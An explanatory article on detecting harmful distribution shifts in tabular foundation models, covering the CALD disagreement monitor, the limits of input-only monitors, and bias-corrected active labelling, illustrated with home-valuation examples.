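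A tabular foundation model receives a table of labelled cases and predicts the labels of new rows without further training. A prior-fitted network (PFN) has learned to do this from millions of synthetic datasets. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) presents CALD, a disagreement monitor for two tabular foundation models, TabPFN and TabICL, and evaluates it separately on harmful and harmless shifts.

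CALD uses a small set of old cases with known labels, called anchors. It briefly retrains the model's output layers to label the anchors correctly while contradicting the model's original answers on the new batch. It then measures the loss on the anchors and, unusually, raises an alarm when that loss is low. If the new homes resemble the anchors, contradicting the old answers tends to make the model mislabel the anchors, and the anchor loss might stay at 0.60. If the new homes are unlike the anchors, the model can do both tasks, and the loss might fall to 0.35.

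On 14 datasets, CALD matched or beat 15 other detectors on harmful shifts and had the best trade-off between detecting them and ignoring harmless ones. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues also report that its signal grew with the harm a shift caused, not with the shift's size. However, they chose the learning rates for the main comparison using data they knew to be shifted, which a user monitoring a new model would not have.

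The theory covers less than the experiments. With K reference batches and a target false-alarm rate of α, the chance of a false alarm on an unshifted batch is at most α + 1/(K + 1), or 6% for α = 0.05 and K = 99. This guarantee does not cover harmless shifts. The detection theorem applies only to very large shifts, and its condition failed on all ten datasets where the researchers checked it. They still found the effect that the theorem relies on in nine of the ten. That effect depends on the model being less sure of its answers on the new batch, so a model that is confidently wrong would probably be harder to catch.

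### Why no score can detect some failures

All these monitors compute their scores from the inputs alone, either directly or through models' confidence, activations or disagreement. They therefore can't detect a change in the relation between inputs and labels if the distribution of inputs stays the same.

To prove this, let X be an input and s(X) any score computed from it. For any set A of possible scores,

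P(s(X) is in A) = P(X is one of the inputs whose score is in A)

The right-hand side depends only on the distribution of the inputs, so if that distribution hasn't changed, neither has the distribution of the scores. The same holds for a whole stream, because whether an alarm has gone off after t cases depends only on X₁, …, Xₜ and on labelled data collected before deployment. (If the monitor also uses random draws, as D3M does, their distribution doesn't change either.) The chance of an alarm is therefore the same as if nothing had changed. This means that a monitor with at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm has at most a 5% chance of detecting a failure that leaves the input distribution unchanged, however much data it collects.

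For example, suppose 80% of a certain kind of home used to sell within 90 days, but only 40% do after a rise in interest rates. A model that still gives these homes a 0.8 chance of selling in that time is now wrong more often than right. Its average squared loss has risen from 0.16 to 0.40, but its self-estimate is still 0.16. If the interest rate were one of the inputs, a monitor could detect the change. But an estimator trained only on years with low rates could not have learned how high rates affect the errors.

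In a recent benchmark of shifted tabular data, the relation between inputs and labels changed in every dataset. Kivimäki and colleagues used synthetic data because they knew of no real tabular datasets in which only the inputs shift. They advise using confidence-based estimates only where nobody expects the relation to change, and note that without labels there is no reliable way to check whether it has.

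### When the estimator shares the model's blind spot

An error estimator can also miss failures when the inputs do change. Suppose a lender's records contain no thatched cottages, and both its valuation model and its error estimator have learned to use only location and floor area. When the lender starts to receive thatched cottages, both treat them as ordinary houses. The valuations may be off by $500,000 while the predicted errors stay at $10,000.

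A second model helps only if it can detect something that the first can't. D3M's alternative models differ only in the last layer, so if the earlier layers give a thatched cottage the same features as an ordinary house, no choice of last layer can separate them. A separate check on the raw inputs could detect the thatched roof, and Kivimäki and colleagues recommend adding one where unfamiliar inputs might appear. This check would not show whether the valuations were wrong or help with hidden damp, which isn't in the inputs.

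### Labelling a few cases

The remedy for both problems is to get some new labels. A lender could pay surveyors to value a few of the homes. Labelling the homes with the highest estimated errors finds more large errors than labelling at random, but the average error for those homes will be far above the average for all homes. *Active Statistical Inference*, in which Zrnic and Candès cut the number of labels needed to study incomes, shows how to correct for the bias from choosing which items to label.

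Each case i gets a known chance πᵢ of being labelled, which is higher when the estimated error is higher. If rᵢ is the predicted error and Eᵢ is the true one, the estimated average error is

average of rᵢ over all cases + (1/n) × sum of (Eᵢ − rᵢ)/πᵢ over the labelled cases

This works like the correction Zhang and colleagues apply to randomly labelled cases, except that dividing by πᵢ makes each labelled case represent similar cases the lender didn't label.

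For example, suppose a lender can afford about 100 labels for 1,000 homes and sets each home's chance in proportion to its predicted error:

| | Low predicted error | High predicted error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Homes | 900 | 100 |
| Predicted error | $10,000 | $90,000 |
| Chance of a label | 1/18 | 1/2 |
| Expected number of labels | 50 | 50 |
| Average true error | $30,000 | $130,000 |

The predicted errors average $18,000, but the true average is $40,000. A plain average of the labelled errors would be $80,000, because half of the labels went to the riskiest tenth of homes. The correction therefore counts each labelled low-error home 18 times and each labelled high-error home twice. The predictions are too low by $20,000 for low-error homes and by $40,000 for high-error homes. With 50 labels of each kind, the correction is (50 × 18 × $20,000 + 50 × 2 × $40,000)/1,000 = $22,000. Adding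 it to $18,000 gives the true average.

If the predictions are right on average and the valuation errors follow normal distributions, choosing homes this way gives a standard error of about $1,400, compared with $2,300 for 100 random labels. It would take about 280 random labels to match that.

The drawback is that homes in a shared blind spot seldom get labels, because their predicted errors are low. If 20 of the 900 low-scoring homes are thatched cottages with large errors, there is about a 32% chance that none of them gets a label, compared with 12% under random sampling. The lender should therefore give every home some chance of being labeled, and it can do this by averaging the chances from the two methods. Averaging lowers the risk of missing every cottage to 20% and raises the standard error in the ordinary case only to about $1,500.
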